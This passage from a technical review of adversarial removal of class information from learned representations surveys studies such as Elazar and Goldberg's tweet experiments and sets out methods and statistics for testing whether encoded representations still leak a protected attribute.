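| Encoder, tested on celebrity faces | Leakage, first classifier | Leakage, stronger classifier |
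|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.564 | 0.572 |
| Adversary, maximum entropy | 0.552 | 0.571 |
| Erasure during training | 0.552 | 0.535 |

Adversarial training reduced leakage a little according to the first test, and hardly at all according to the second. The paper attributes part of the fall in the last row to its own procedure, since the stronger classifier can overfit when there is little class information to find. Each method was run only three times, and the differences are small. All the methods scored below the floor on a second collection of faces, so there was little class information to recover in the first place.

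### Several cues for one class

A class usually shows up in an input in more than one way. Suppose the encoder outputs z = (10y, y), where y is the class label, so either number is enough to identify the class. If both of the adversary's weights start at zero, its first step changes the first weight ten times as much as the second. The first number then contributes a hundred times as much as the second to the adversary's score, and the gradient passed back to the encoder is ten times larger for the first number.

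Suppose the encoder responds by setting the first number to zero. The adversary's weight on the second number is still tiny, so its predictions fall to nearly 50/50, even though the second number alone is enough to identify the class. When the adversary starts relying on the second number, the encoder can suppress that one instead. By then the adversary may have stopped penalising the first number, so the encoder can use it again if that helps the reconstruction. The encoder suppresses one number at a time, and the code always contains class information.

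Weak cues can also add up. Suppose each of 101 yes-or-no features matches the class 55% of the time, with independent errors. An adversary that uses only one of them is right 55% of the time, which looks close to guessing. A majority vote over all of them is right about 84% of the time.

### When the decoder needs the class from z

An earlier section showed that class information in z can lower the overall loss when s is incomplete. It can also do so when s is wrong. Suppose the data contain 500 ones and 500 sevens, and the frozen s encoder encodes ten of the sevens as ones. The decoder then draws ones for those ten images, and their reconstruction error is large. If z marks them as exceptions, the decoder can draw sevens.

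The mark occurs only on sevens, so it reveals the class of ten images with certainty. But even a perfect adversary would be right only 51% of the time, and the leakage would be about 0.010 bits. The encoder keeps the mark if doing so improves reconstruction by more than λ times this leakage. Someone who saw 51% accuracy would probably call it chance.

### Adversaries that stop learning

The adversary can also reach a state that further training cannot fix. Suppose z is +3 for one class and −3 for the other, and the adversary has a single hidden unit that computes max(0, z − 2). The unit outputs 1 for the first class and 0 for the second, so the adversary identifies the class perfectly. If the encoder then shrinks its codes to +1 and −1, the unit outputs 0 for both, and the adversary can only predict the class frequencies. Because the unit's output is flat at zero, its weights receive no gradient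 and stop changing. The decoder can still recover the original codes by multiplying z by three.

Öztürk and colleagues guard against this problem by standardising the adversary's input, much as batch normalisation does. The adversary then receives the same input for codes of ±3 and ±1, so the encoder gains nothing by shrinking them. Restarting the adversary from new random weights is another possible remedy.

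### The experiment on tweets

The best-known demonstration that class signal can survive is Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They wanted a network that processes text without using the writer's race, gender or age. In their system, a second classifier, rather than a decoder, kept the code useful by performing a main task with it.

They chose two main tasks with no obvious connection to these attributes: predicting whether a tweet originally contained a happy or a sad emoji, and predicting whether it mentioned another user. They first removed the emojis and user names from the text. For race, they used a large collection of tweets in which an automatic method had estimated each author's race from location and word use. They kept only the tweets with a confidence above 80%. The labels are therefore proxies, and unusually easy to predict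 from language. For gender and age (18–34 or 35 and over), they used tweets from 436 people whose details annotators had looked up.

Each data set had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development. Elazar and Goldberg balanced both the main label and the attribute, so that guessing either would be right 50% of the time and knowing one did not help predict the other. This makes accuracy easy to interpret. It also means that leakage cannot be explained by the main task requiring the attribute.

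The encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word and outputs 300 numbers. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units and was trained through gradient reversal with a weight of 1. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call the attacker, on its outputs. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development tweets.

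For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell early in training and then fluctuated around 50%. After 50 epochs it was 49.0%. The fresh classifier reached 56.0% on the same codes. The other settings showed the same pattern:

| Main task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
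| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was within one point of 50% in three of these settings and about four points away in the setting with mentions and race. Adversarial training had clearly removed some information about race. It had removed very little information about gender and age, though the adversary's accuracy suggested that it had removed nearly all of it.

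With 10,000 development tweets, sampling error is about half a point, so the gap between 49.0% and 56.0% is too large to be noise. The fresh classifier had no advantage in size or data. Elazar and Goldberg describe the setting as the worst possible for it, because it trained on the same tweets from which the encoder had learned to remove class information. When they used 166,000 tweets that had played no part in training, its accuracy rose to 59.7%.

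This rise suggests overfitting, in which the encoder and adversary together remove class information from the training tweets but not from new ones, but Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoded training tweets still contained it too. They trained new classifiers on 90% of the encoded training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, whereas it would have been about 50% if the encoder had removed the information.

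The remaining explanation is that the adversary's training failed. A classifier of the same size found the class signal once the codes stopped changing, so a limited architecture cannot be the whole explanation. The results best fit the idea that the adversary failed because the codes kept changing while it trained. However, Elazar and Goldberg did not isolate this effect, and the results would look much the same if the encoder had suppressed several cues in turn.

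An accuracy of 56% could mean that the representation reveals a little about every author's race, or that it reveals race completely for 12% of authors and not at all for the rest. To see which tweets revealed their authors' race, the researchers repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random seeds and trained a fresh classifier for each. At least nine of the ten classifiers agreed on 946 development tweets, and their shared prediction was correct for 776 of these, or 82%. So for some authors the protection was much worse than the average suggests.

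Many of these tweets contained telling words or constructions, such as "Naw" or "Going over Bae house", but not the most obvious markers of dialect. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that the leakage came from rare words, which may get too few updates in training for the adversary to affect them. Words from the consistently classified tweets were rarer than words from tweets on which the classifiers split evenly. But rare words cannot be the main source, because most of the leakage came from the recurrent layer rather than the word vectors. When Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of a leaky encoder with the recurrent layer of a better-protected one, a fresh classifier scored 59.3%. With the leaky recurrent layer and the better-protected word vectors, the score was 67.8%.

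### Larger adversaries, higher weights and ensembles

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it between 500 and 8,000 hidden units, setting its weight between 0.5 and 5, or training the encoder against several adversaries with different random initializations. The fresh classifier always had 300 units. The table shows how far its accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points, with a range where they tried several values.

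| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One, 300 units, weight 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One, 500 to 8,000 units | 6.2 to 8.1 | 5.4 to 8.9 | 4.3 to 10.2 |
| One, weights from 0.5 to 5 | 6.8 to 10.2 | 4.9 to 7.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Two | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Three | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Five | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

No setting reduced leakage to zero. The adversary's size had no consistent effect, which is further evidence that size was not the main problem. For gender, the largest of the five adversaries worked best. For age, 500 units worked best, and 5,000 left more leakage than training with no adversary. For race, every larger adversary did slightly worse than the original.

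Higher weights gave equally erratic results. The lowest figure in the table, 3.2 points for age, came from a weight of 5, but accuracy on the main task fell from 74.7% without an adversary to 69.0%. On the sentiment task, the same weight reduced the main classifier's accuracy to chance.

Five adversaries did better than one on all three attributes, as one would expect if different adversaries had picked up different cues. The method does not ensure that they do, because the adversaries differ only in their starting weights. Larger ensembles also made training less stable. With five adversaries, main-task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five epochs, and with ten, the model could not learn the main task. On a version of the data in which race and sentiment were correlated, five adversaries reduced the leakage from 10.6 points to 8.6, but two or three increased it.

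Elazar and Goldberg also restarted the adversary at intervals, gave it a head start, added layers to it and applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Neither these changes nor combinations such as ensembles of larger adversaries improved on the results in the table. Because restarting didn't help, a single stuck adversary is less likely to have been the cause. Differences of a point or so between settings mean little, because the table reports no variation between runs.

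### Does the signal carry over to new data?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, raised an objection in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They repeated the gender and age experiments, testing on authors who were not in the training data. After adversarial training, fresh classifiers still beat chance, scoring 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age.

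Barrett and colleagues then applied the same classifiers to codes of text from other sources. Accuracy on gender was 52.6% on tweets by 100 new authors, not significantly different from chance, and 50.7% on another Twitter collection. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, nearly all results were close to 50%, apart from 55.1% for age on blogs. They concluded that the classifiers had relied on patterns specific to one sample, such as a topic that happened to be popular with one group in that collection. The same was true of the encoder trained without an adversary, so they argued that the original experiment had not established a general bias in either encoder.

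This narrows the original result without overturning it. The classifier's failure on hotel reviews shows that the patterns it learned don't carry over to them, but the codes of those reviews could still contain gender information. Checking that would require a classifier trained on them. Barrett and colleagues also left out race, where leakage was largest and where a classifier had scored 59.7% on the unseen tweets. They say their results do not affect the main point of the 2018 paper, that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute. In that paper, the adversary guessed at chance even though the data it trained on still carried a signal.

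### Later replications

The problem persists in newer systems. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity. The code was supposed to hold no information about the animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring platform or the source study. In every training step, they updated the adversary five times to make it a strong attacker and updated the encoder twice on its adversarial loss.

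During training, the adversary's loss rose and levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes, both signs that the codes were losing attribute information. But when Paul and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the finished codes, it recovered all four kinds of attribute better than the same classifier with shuffled labels. Leakage mostly fell as they increased the weight of the adversary's loss from 0 to 50, but not steadily, and it did not disappear.

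The linear classifier that found the signal was much simpler than the adversary, which had several layers and a separate branch for each attribute, so reading the signal did not require a powerful network. Paul and colleagues point to limited adversaries and to attributes correlated with age, which the encoder needs to predict. Correlation can explain why the encoder kept the information, but not why an adversary would miss what a linear classifier can find. Two training details may have contributed. The age-prediction updates used a learning rate five times that of the encoder's adversarial updates, so the codes may have kept changing for reasons unrelated to the adversary. Paul and colleagues also kept the version of each model that predicted age best, which need not be the version that leaked least.

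Experiments on images found similar results, with larger reductions. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise objects (on the COCO dataset) or activities (on imSitu) while an adversary tried to predict the gender of the people shown. They then trained new four-layer classifiers to predict gender from the networks' outputs.

| Data | Without adversary | With adversary | Expected from the correct labels alone |
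|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 70.5% | 64.9% | 60.4% |
| imSitu | 76.9% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
| COCO, balanced | 63.2% | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| imSitu, balanced | 74.8% | 57.5% | 52.9% |

Objects and activities are themselves clues to gender, so the last column estimates how well a classifier could guess gender from the correct labels after random errors had made them as inaccurate as the network's output. On imSitu, adversarial training removed about two-thirds of the excess over this level, and the F1 score on the main task, which combines missed and false detections, fell by 2.3 points. The excess never reached zero, and these classifiers saw only the outputs, so the codes inside the network may have leaked more.

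### Cases where removal seemed to work

*Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen, 2018) reports its strongest result on news articles, where the task was to predict an article's topic while hiding which of five frequently mentioned people it named. On one collection, adversarial training reduced a new classifier's F-score for identifying those people from 21.7% to zero, and reduced topic accuracy from 44.3% to 38.6%. On reviews labelled with the writer's age and gender, the effect on the new classifier's accuracy was much smaller, ranging from a small increase to a reduction of 4.4 points.

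An F-score of zero means that the classifier never correctly predicted that a person was present, but it does not establish independence. A classifier that always predicts "absent" has an F-score of zero, yet its probabilities may still differ from article to article, as they did between thin and thick strokes. Coavoux and colleagues caution that one classifier's failure is not enough evidence that a code is safe.

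A hospital study shows another way to get a misleading result. In *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training*, Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022) predicted COVID-19 test results from blood tests and vital signs while hiding the patient's age, gender and ethnicity. When the adversarial encoder's codes replaced the ordinary encoder's, the attacking classifier's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.57 for age, from 0.69 to 0.46 for gender, and from 0.63 to 0.51 for ethnicity.

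But they had trained these classifiers on the ordinary encoder's codes and did not retrain them for the adversarial encoder. In the one-number example, a classifier trained on z = y would be wrong about every input once the encoder switched to z = −y, though no information had been lost. Their results suggest that something like this happened, because the same classifiers scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on codes from another encoder, which was trained with added noise and no demographic labels. The test is relevant to an intruder who has never seen labelled codes from the new encoder, but it is weak evidence of what those codes contain.

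TEMPER is the most convincing success among these. Öztürk and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on the finished codes and used the most accurate one to measure leakage. With gender accuracy held to at most 52.5%, where guessing gives 50%, their system still accepted 82.4% of genuine matches between faces, against 76.7% for the best earlier method at the same level of leakage. However, they trained the classifiers on one collection of faces and tested them on another. Given Barrett and colleagues' results, it would be useful to know how well a classifier trained on the second collection would do.

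## Testing whether the class signal is gone

If a newly trained classifier predicts the class of unseen inputs from z better than the baseline, z contains class information. If it doesn't beat the baseline, the result is harder to interpret, because a classifier can fail for reasons unrelated to z. A good test therefore needs evidence that it would have found leakage if there had been any.

### The procedure

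1. Freeze the encoder and compute z for every input. If the encoder outputs a distribution, use the samples that later programs will receive.
2. Take data that neither the encoder nor the adversary trained on, and split it into a training part, a validation part and a test part for the fresh classifiers. Keep all the inputs from one person or object in the same part, unless the label is that person or object.
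3. Train several kinds of fresh classifier, each until its validation loss stops falling.
4. Compare their test accuracy with the share of the largest class, and their test cross-entropy with that of the class frequencies.
5. Repeat the training with shuffled labels. A classifier that beats the baseline on these points to a mistake in the test, such as choosing the best of many classifiers by their test scores.
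6. Repeat it on codes that certainly leak, such as those of an encoder trained without an adversary, or z with an extra number that matches the label slightly more often than chance. If the classifiers miss this signal, their failure on z means little.
7. Report both measures with standard errors, for encoders trained from several random seeds.
8. Check that z still describes the rest of the input and that s does not.

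The data must be new to the encoder because removal can work better on the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* explains this for linear erasure, which relies on averages estimated from a sample. Errors in those estimates can leave a linear dependence in new data that is absent from the sample. New data also help the fresh classifier, as Elazar and Goldberg found with tweets.

People often miss leakage by stopping training too early. In Pittaluga and colleagues' experiments, for example, fresh classifiers needed at least a million updates to find the hidden category.

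### Which classifiers to train

Testing with one kind of classifier is not enough, even if it is a neural network. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) tests erased codes with two kinds. One is a network with two hidden layers, trained from three random seeds. The other is a support vector machine with a radial kernel, run with seven settings. It classifies a new code by its distance from training codes.

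On some codes the networks did worse than the support vector machine. When the researchers used a transformation to reduce the codes' dimension and trained the networks again, the networks were about as accurate as the support vector machine. A transformation of z cannot add information about the class, so the original codes must already have contained it. The paper attributes the earlier failures mainly to "training difficulty rather than successful erasure". It is therefore worth giving the classifiers a standardised and a compressed version of z as well as z itself.

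Linear and non-linear tests can give very different results. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, applied several erasure methods to codes from standard image and text networks. They scored leakage as 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, where balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies. The score is 0% at chance and 100% for perfect prediction.

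The table below gives the scores of a network with one to three hidden layers. A linear classifier scored under 10 on every erased code in the table. Unlike LEACE, KRaM and Obliviator are meant to remove non-linear information too.

| Data and label to remove | Original code | LEACE | Obliviator | KRaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs, land or water background | 80 | 75 | 68 | 41 |
| Biographies of surgeons and nurses, gender | 99 | 98 | 93 | 77 |
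| Tweets, dialect | 56 | 55 | 50 | 36 |
| Online comments, mention of gender or sexuality | 43 | 36 | 21 | 11 |

After LEACE, the code for the biographies passed the linear test, but a small network could still predict gender from it with a balanced accuracy of about 99%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Obliviator and KRaM. For methods with adjustable settings, Pont and Garth kept only the settings that passed the linear test, then chose the one with the best accuracy on the main task. This favours settings that remove just enough to pass, so both methods might have removed more if the selection had used a non-linear test. Similarly, tuning λ against a weak classifier will tend to find encoders that hide the class from that classifier but keep it in a form that other classifiers can detect.

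### Why accuracy can hide leakage

The thin and thick strokes at the start showed that a code can leak without raising accuracy at all. The effect can be large. Take three classes with frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose z has two equally common values:

| Value of z | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The rows average to the class frequencies. Class 1 is the best guess for both values, so the best possible accuracy is 70%, which is the chance level. But the entropy of the labels is 0.802 nats and the average entropy of the two rows is 0.700 nats, so the leakage is 0.102 nats (0.147 bits), or about 13% of the uncertainty about the class. An input with value B is more than five times as likely to belong to class 3 as one with value A.

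Accuracy would not reveal this leak, however large the test set. Cross-entropy would reveal it with about 150 test examples, provided the classifier had learned the right probabilities. The test subtracts the classifier's loss on each example from the loss of always predicting the class frequencies. These differences average 0.102 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.415, so with 150 examples their mean is three standard errors above zero.

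Balanced accuracy may not help here. A classifier trained in the ordinary way would still always predict class 1, which gives a balanced accuracy of one third, the same as guessing. If the three classes are weighted equally in training, the classifier predicts class 1 for A and class 3 for B, and its balanced accuracy rises to 49.8%. Pont and Garth balance only the score, not the training of their main linear and non-linear classifiers, so on data with unequal classes their leakage score can be zero for a code that leaks.

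Cross-entropy can also miss a leak when the classifier is overconfident. Suppose a classifier is right 60% of the time on two equally common classes but always assigns 99% probability to its prediction. Its loss is 1.85 nats, far worse than the 0.693 from giving each class 50%, even though its accuracy shows that some class information remains. Lowering its confidence to 60% brings the loss down to 0.673. Modern networks are often overconfident, so the tester should adjust the confidence on the validation data before measuring the loss on the test data. Reporting both accuracy and cross-entropy is safest, since each can reveal leaks that the other misses.

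### How much test data is enough

An accuracy of p, measured on n independent examples, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose z allows 51% accuracy where guessing gives 50%. For the one-point excess to equal three standard errors, n must satisfy

0.01 = 3 × √(0.25/n), so n = 22,500.

If the threshold is one point above chance, the test misses a one-point leak about half the time, because the measured excess varies around one point. Detecting that leak in nine tests out of ten takes about 46,000 examples. With 10,000 examples the threshold is 1.5 points, and with 1,000 it is 4.7. The threshold is three standard errors rather than the usual two because someone who trains a dozen classifiers and reports the best one has a dozen chances of a false alarm.

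Small test sets can reveal only large leaks. On the JAFFE photographs, the adversary of Feutry and colleagues identified the woman in 16 of the 74 test photographs (21.62%). Guessing would be right 10% of the time, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the representation almost certainly leaked her identity. But by the same standard, a leak of ten points would have counted as chance.

A result that looks like chance can also turn out to be leakage when compared with the right baseline. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues report that a classifier predicting the digit from z had an error of 87.0%, compared with 90.0% for random guessing, and they describe z, the unspecified code, as "almost agnostic" to the class. However, the digits are not equally common. In the standard test set, 1,135 of the 10,000 images are ones, so always answering "one" gives an accuracy of 11.35%. The classifier's accuracy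 was 13.0%. If Hadad and colleagues used the standard test set, this is 1.65 points above the correct baseline, or about five standard errors. Their z almost certainly contained information about the digit.

It is harder to say how much class information z carries. If the ten digits were equally common and each z ruled out two of them, the best accuracy would rise only from 10% to 12.5%, but the leakage would be 0.223 nats, nearly a tenth of the uncertainty about the digit. Other codes with the same accuracy would leak much less. Hadad and colleagues report no cross-entropy. They say only that they ran a classification algorithm on each code, so it is unclear whether they trained a new classifier or reused the adversary. If they reused the adversary, a new classifier might have done better.

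In their results on the Yale-B faces, the test error from z was 96.3%, against 96.4% for guessing. With roughly 75 test images for each of 28 people, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the difference is well within the noise, and a leak of one point would be too. For the NORB toys, the error was 79.2%, against 80.0% for guessing. The test set has 24,300 images per camera, but they show only 25 toys, five in each category, under six kinds of lighting, at nine heights and from 18 directions. If the images were independent, the difference would be about three standard errors. But a classifier that happens to recognise one toy will be right about hundreds of related images, so the number of toys limits the precision more than the number of images does. The result therefore does not settle whether z leaks.

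When examples come in groups like this, the standard error has to come from comparing whole toys or people. The shuffled-label control also has to keep the groups together, by giving all images of one toy the same shuffled label.

### From one classifier's loss to a guarantee

Someone who publishes z would like to know how well any classifier could predict the class from it, including classifiers nobody has tried. Feutry and colleagues give a bound on this, based on Fano's inequality, which links error rates to entropy.

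Suppose a classifier reads z and is wrong a fraction t of the time. Someone who knows only its guess is uncertain whether the guess is right, which contributes at most

h(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t).

If the guess is wrong, the true class is one of the other K − 1, which adds at most t log(K − 1). The uncertainty that remains after reading z cannot be larger than the two together:

H(y|z) ≤ g(t), where g(t) = h(t) + t log(K − 1).

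The function g increases as t goes from 0 to 1 − 1/K, so inverting it gives a lower bound on the error of any classifier, t ≥ g⁻¹(H(y|z)). The more uncertainty z leaves about the class, the higher this bound.

H(y|z) is unknown, so Feutry and colleagues replace it with their adversary's loss, which equals H(y|z) plus the penalty D for imperfect predictions. The loss therefore usually overestimates H(y|z), which makes the calculated minimum error too high. Suppose there are ten classes, the true H(y|z) is 1.5 nats, and the adversary's loss is 2.0 nats. The calculation then gives a minimum error of about 60%, which would mean that no classifier could be right more than 40% of the time. The valid bound is 38%, which allows an accuracy of up to 62%. In the exclusive-or example, a linear adversary has a loss of log 2, which gives a minimum error of 50%, but a small non-linear network makes no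 errors.

Feutry and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical guarantee would require a limit on D, which they leave outside the scope of their paper. They offer some support for the approximation by showing that, on the Pen-digits data, the accuracy calculated from the bound closely followed the adversary's actual accuracy as λ changed. But both curves come from the same adversary, so their agreement shows only that its loss and accuracy are consistent with each other, not whether another classifier would do better.

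The printed bound also subtracts the mutual information from log K, when it should subtract it from H(y). These quantities are equal only if all classes are equally common. With class frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a z that contains no class information, the printed bound gives a minimum error of 66.7%, yet always guessing the largest class is wrong only 30% of the time. Using H(y) gives 28.9%, a valid lower bound close to the true minimum of 30%.

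### Estimating the mutual information

Several estimators give the leakage as a single number, in nats. A nearest-neighbour estimator can use the distances between codes to measure how closely each code is surrounded by others of its own class. A neural estimator called MINE trains a network to distinguish real pairs of codes and labels from shuffled pairs. Both can detect leaks that don't change the most likely class, like the one between A and B.

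The nearest-neighbour and neural estimators both underestimated mutual information when Slavutsky and colleagues used them on simulated data for which the correct value can be calculated. Each input was the sum of two random numbers, and the label recorded whether one of them, w, was positive. Since w determines the label exactly and the two labels are equally common, the mutual information between w and the label is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. For values of w drawn from the correct distribution given the input and label, the nearest-neighbour estimate was 0.643 (7% too low) and the neural estimate was 0.493 (29% too low). In a test for leakage, an underestimate can hide class information that is still present. These codes were also single numbers, and estimation usually gets harder as the dimension grows.

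The estimators can also disagree with each other. On the Swiss roll data, the nearest-neighbour estimate of the information shared by one model's two codes was 2.63 nats, while the MINE estimate was 0.31. Slavutsky and colleagues write that the two estimators rank the methods consistently even though the values differ, which is often but not always true in their tables. On the simulated sums, three models were ranked by how close the label information in z came to the correct value. Slavutsky and colleagues' own model ranked last using nearest neighbours and first using MINE. The differences between the models were small, so probably neither ranking means much.

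An estimate of the leakage in z is more useful if the same estimator has also been tested on codes of the same size and dimension whose leakage is known. Adding a noisy copy of the label to a code of pure noise produces such a code. If the estimator returns 0.01 nats when the true value is 0.10, a result of 0.01 for z could also mean a true value of about 0.10.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports description length alongside classifier accuracy. Description length is the number of bits needed to send the class labels to someone who already has the codes. Both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch, so the total is small if the classifier learns the class quickly. This measure can distinguish codes that need a hundred training examples to reach a given accuracy from codes that need a hundred thousand. It is therefore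 a good measure of how much work an intruder would need to do. But a long description does not show that an encoder has removed the class information, because the classifier may just be slow to find it.

### Kernel independence tests

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure that Cai and colleagues use to reduce dependence between two codes, can also test whether z depends on the label, without a classifier. It computes a similarity for every pair of codes and another for the corresponding pair of labels, and measures whether the two vary together. To judge the result, one shuffles the labels many times, recalculates HSIC each time, and checks whether the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

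Simai and colleagues train their encoder to lower HSIC because, with a characteristic kernel such as a Gaussian, the population value of HSIC is zero only if z and the label are independent. A test using such a kernel can therefore detect the exclusive-or code, which linear classifiers miss.

That property holds with unlimited data. In a finite sample, the test can easily miss a dependence that is much finer than the kernel's width. Suppose z is a number between 0 and 1, and the class alternates every 0.001. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, neighbouring codes are practically identical, so HSIC is almost zero even though z determines the class. A much narrower kernel could detect the pattern, but it would need enough codes in each band.

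HSIC is also hard to interpret as an amount of class information. Simai and colleagues point out that it depends on the kernel and its width, while mutual information stays the same under any reversible change to z. Dividing every code by a thousand keeps all the class information, but with a fixed kernel width it can bring HSIC close to zero. The tester should therefore set the width from the typical distance between codes, and try several widths.

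If the encoder was trained to minimize HSIC, a low HSIC with the same kernel is about as informative as the failure of an adversary that the encoder was trained against. The test should use a different kernel, and newly trained classifiers are still necessary. Simai and colleagues support their results with dependence tests on held-out data and with non-linear classifiers. They state that their theory describes ideal codes and does not guarantee that training will reach them.

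### Plots, neighbours and swapped codes

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *D-LORD for Motion Stylization*, rely mainly on plots. Their system splits recordings of human movement into a class code, for the performer's identity or emotion, and a content code, for the action. They first used t-SNE, which plots codes in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together. The class codes clustered by class and the content codes by action. These clusters confirm that each code contains what it should, but they do not test for leakage.

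To look for leakage, they trained a linear classifier to predict the action from the class code and plotted its two-dimensional view. They saw no clusters and concluded that the class code contains no information about the action. They checked the content code for information about the class in the same way. But one of their data sets has 11 actions, so this kind of classifier can use up to ten directions, and the plot shows only two. A linear classifier also misses any non-linear information. Reporting the classifier's accuracy would have been more informative than the plot and would have taken no extra training.

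They also found that, on the same data, class codes lay about 0.002 from the centre of their own class and between 0.22 and 0.37 from the centres of the others. The tiny differences within a class can still carry as much information as large ones, because subtracting each class's centre and multiplying by a hundred would make them as easy to read as any other code. There is good reason to expect little leakage, since the first stage of training gives all recordings of one class exactly the same class code, but the encoders that later imitate those codes for new recordings have no such restriction.

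Nearest-neighbour retrieval is better at finding leakage than at ruling it out. One picks an input, finds the inputs with the most similar z, and looks at their classes. Hadad and colleagues did this with cartoon characters. Searching by z returned apparently random characters in the same pose, and searching by s returned the same character in different poses. But Hadad and colleagues noticed that hair style and colour rarely changed among the neighbours in Mathieu and colleagues' results, which suggests that z had kept some of the character's identity there.

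Counting how often neighbours share the query's class makes retrieval more objective. If z is independent of the class, the probability that a neighbour shares the query's class is the sum of the squared class frequencies. For frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 this is 54%, so neighbours that match more than half the time may not be evidence of leakage. Retrieval can also miss leaks, because the numbers that vary most dominate the distances. Suppose one number in z ranges from −100 to 100 with the slant of a digit, and another is +0.01 or −0.01 depending on the class. The neighbours will then have similar slants but random classes, while a linear classifier on standardised codes would find the class. In the exclusive-or code, neighbours always share a class but a linear classifier finds nothing.

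Swapping codes tests only how the decoder uses z. Even if the swapped images look right, z may still contain the class, because the decoder may ignore that information when s also supplies it. A failed swap can also have causes other than leakage. On Yale-B, Hadad and colleagues could transfer the lighting from one face to another almost perfectly, but not the position of the head. They suspected that some positions were missing from the training data. The error when classifying these faces from z was almost exactly at chance, so the classifier detected no leakage despite the faults in the images.

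### Checking that both codes do their jobs

Leakage tests cannot detect collapse. A simple check is to replace each input's z with the z of another input from the same class and measure how much the reconstruction error rises. If the error hardly changes, the decoder is not using z. If content such as slant or pose is labeled, another check is whether a classifier can predict those labels from z.

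Slavutsky and colleagues give an example in which leakage scores alone would have been misleading. They studied 13,999 blood cells from lupus patients, roughly half of them stimulated with interferon. They wanted to remove the stimulation label from z and keep the cell type. They clustered the codes automatically and scored how well the clusters matched each property, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. For stimulation, their method and an older one, CSVAE, both scored 0.002, so they seemed to have removed the label equally well. But for cell type, their method scored 0.716 and CSVAE only 0.406.

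Clustering is a weak test of leakage, however, because clusters follow the largest differences between codes, which here are probably differences between cell types. Clustering could miss a small shift caused by the stimulation within each type, but a fresh classifier might find it.

Testing s for content needs the same care as testing z for the class. In their stock-market experiment, Hadad and colleagues sorted stocks into four groups by beta, which z should contain and s should not. Logistic regression identified the right group 35% of the time from z and 26% from s, where guessing gives 25%. The low score on s does not show that s lacks information about beta, because the same classifier also scored 26% on the raw data. The encoder computes z from the raw data, so the raw data must contain at least as much information about beta as z does, but logistic regression could not find it in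 that form. A non-linear classifier that succeeds on the raw data would be a fairer test of s.

### Interpreting the results together

The table lists common combinations of results, the most likely explanation for each, and what to do in each case. "Baseline" means the largest class's share of the examples when the measure is accuracy, and the loss from always predicting the class frequencies when it is cross-entropy.

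| Pattern of results | Likely diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary is at the baseline, but a fresh classifier beats it | The adversary fell behind the encoder or stopped learning | Update the adversary more often, slow the encoder, or use several adversaries, then test again |
| Linear classifiers are at the baseline, but non-linear ones beat it | z holds the class in a non-linear form | Train against a non-linear adversary, or claim protection against linear classifiers only |
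| Accuracy is at the baseline, but cross-entropy is better | z changes the class probabilities without changing the best guess | Treat it as leakage and report the gain in nats |
| Accuracy beats the baseline, but cross-entropy is worse | The classifier is overconfident | Adjust its confidence on the validation data and measure again |
| A classifier trained on shuffled labels also beats the baseline | The test is faulty | Check how the data were split and how the classifiers were chosen |
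| All classifiers are at the baseline, but they also miss a planted signal | The test is too weak to detect leakage | Use more data, longer training and other kinds of classifier |
| Swapped images look right, but a classifier reads the class from z | The decoder ignores class information that z still contains | Accept it if people will see only the images, otherwise continue removing it |
| z shows no leakage, but replacing it hardly affects reconstruction | z has collapsed, or s holds the whole input | Lower λ, or limit what s can hold |
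| z shows no leakage and is useful, but classifiers read the content from s | s has absorbed some of the style | Reduce the size of s, or train an adversary on it |
| z shows no leakage, the classifiers find a planted signal, and both codes do their jobs | Any remaining leakage is below what these classifiers can detect | Report the smallest planted signal that they found, and test again on new kinds of data |

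## Removing class information without a trained adversary

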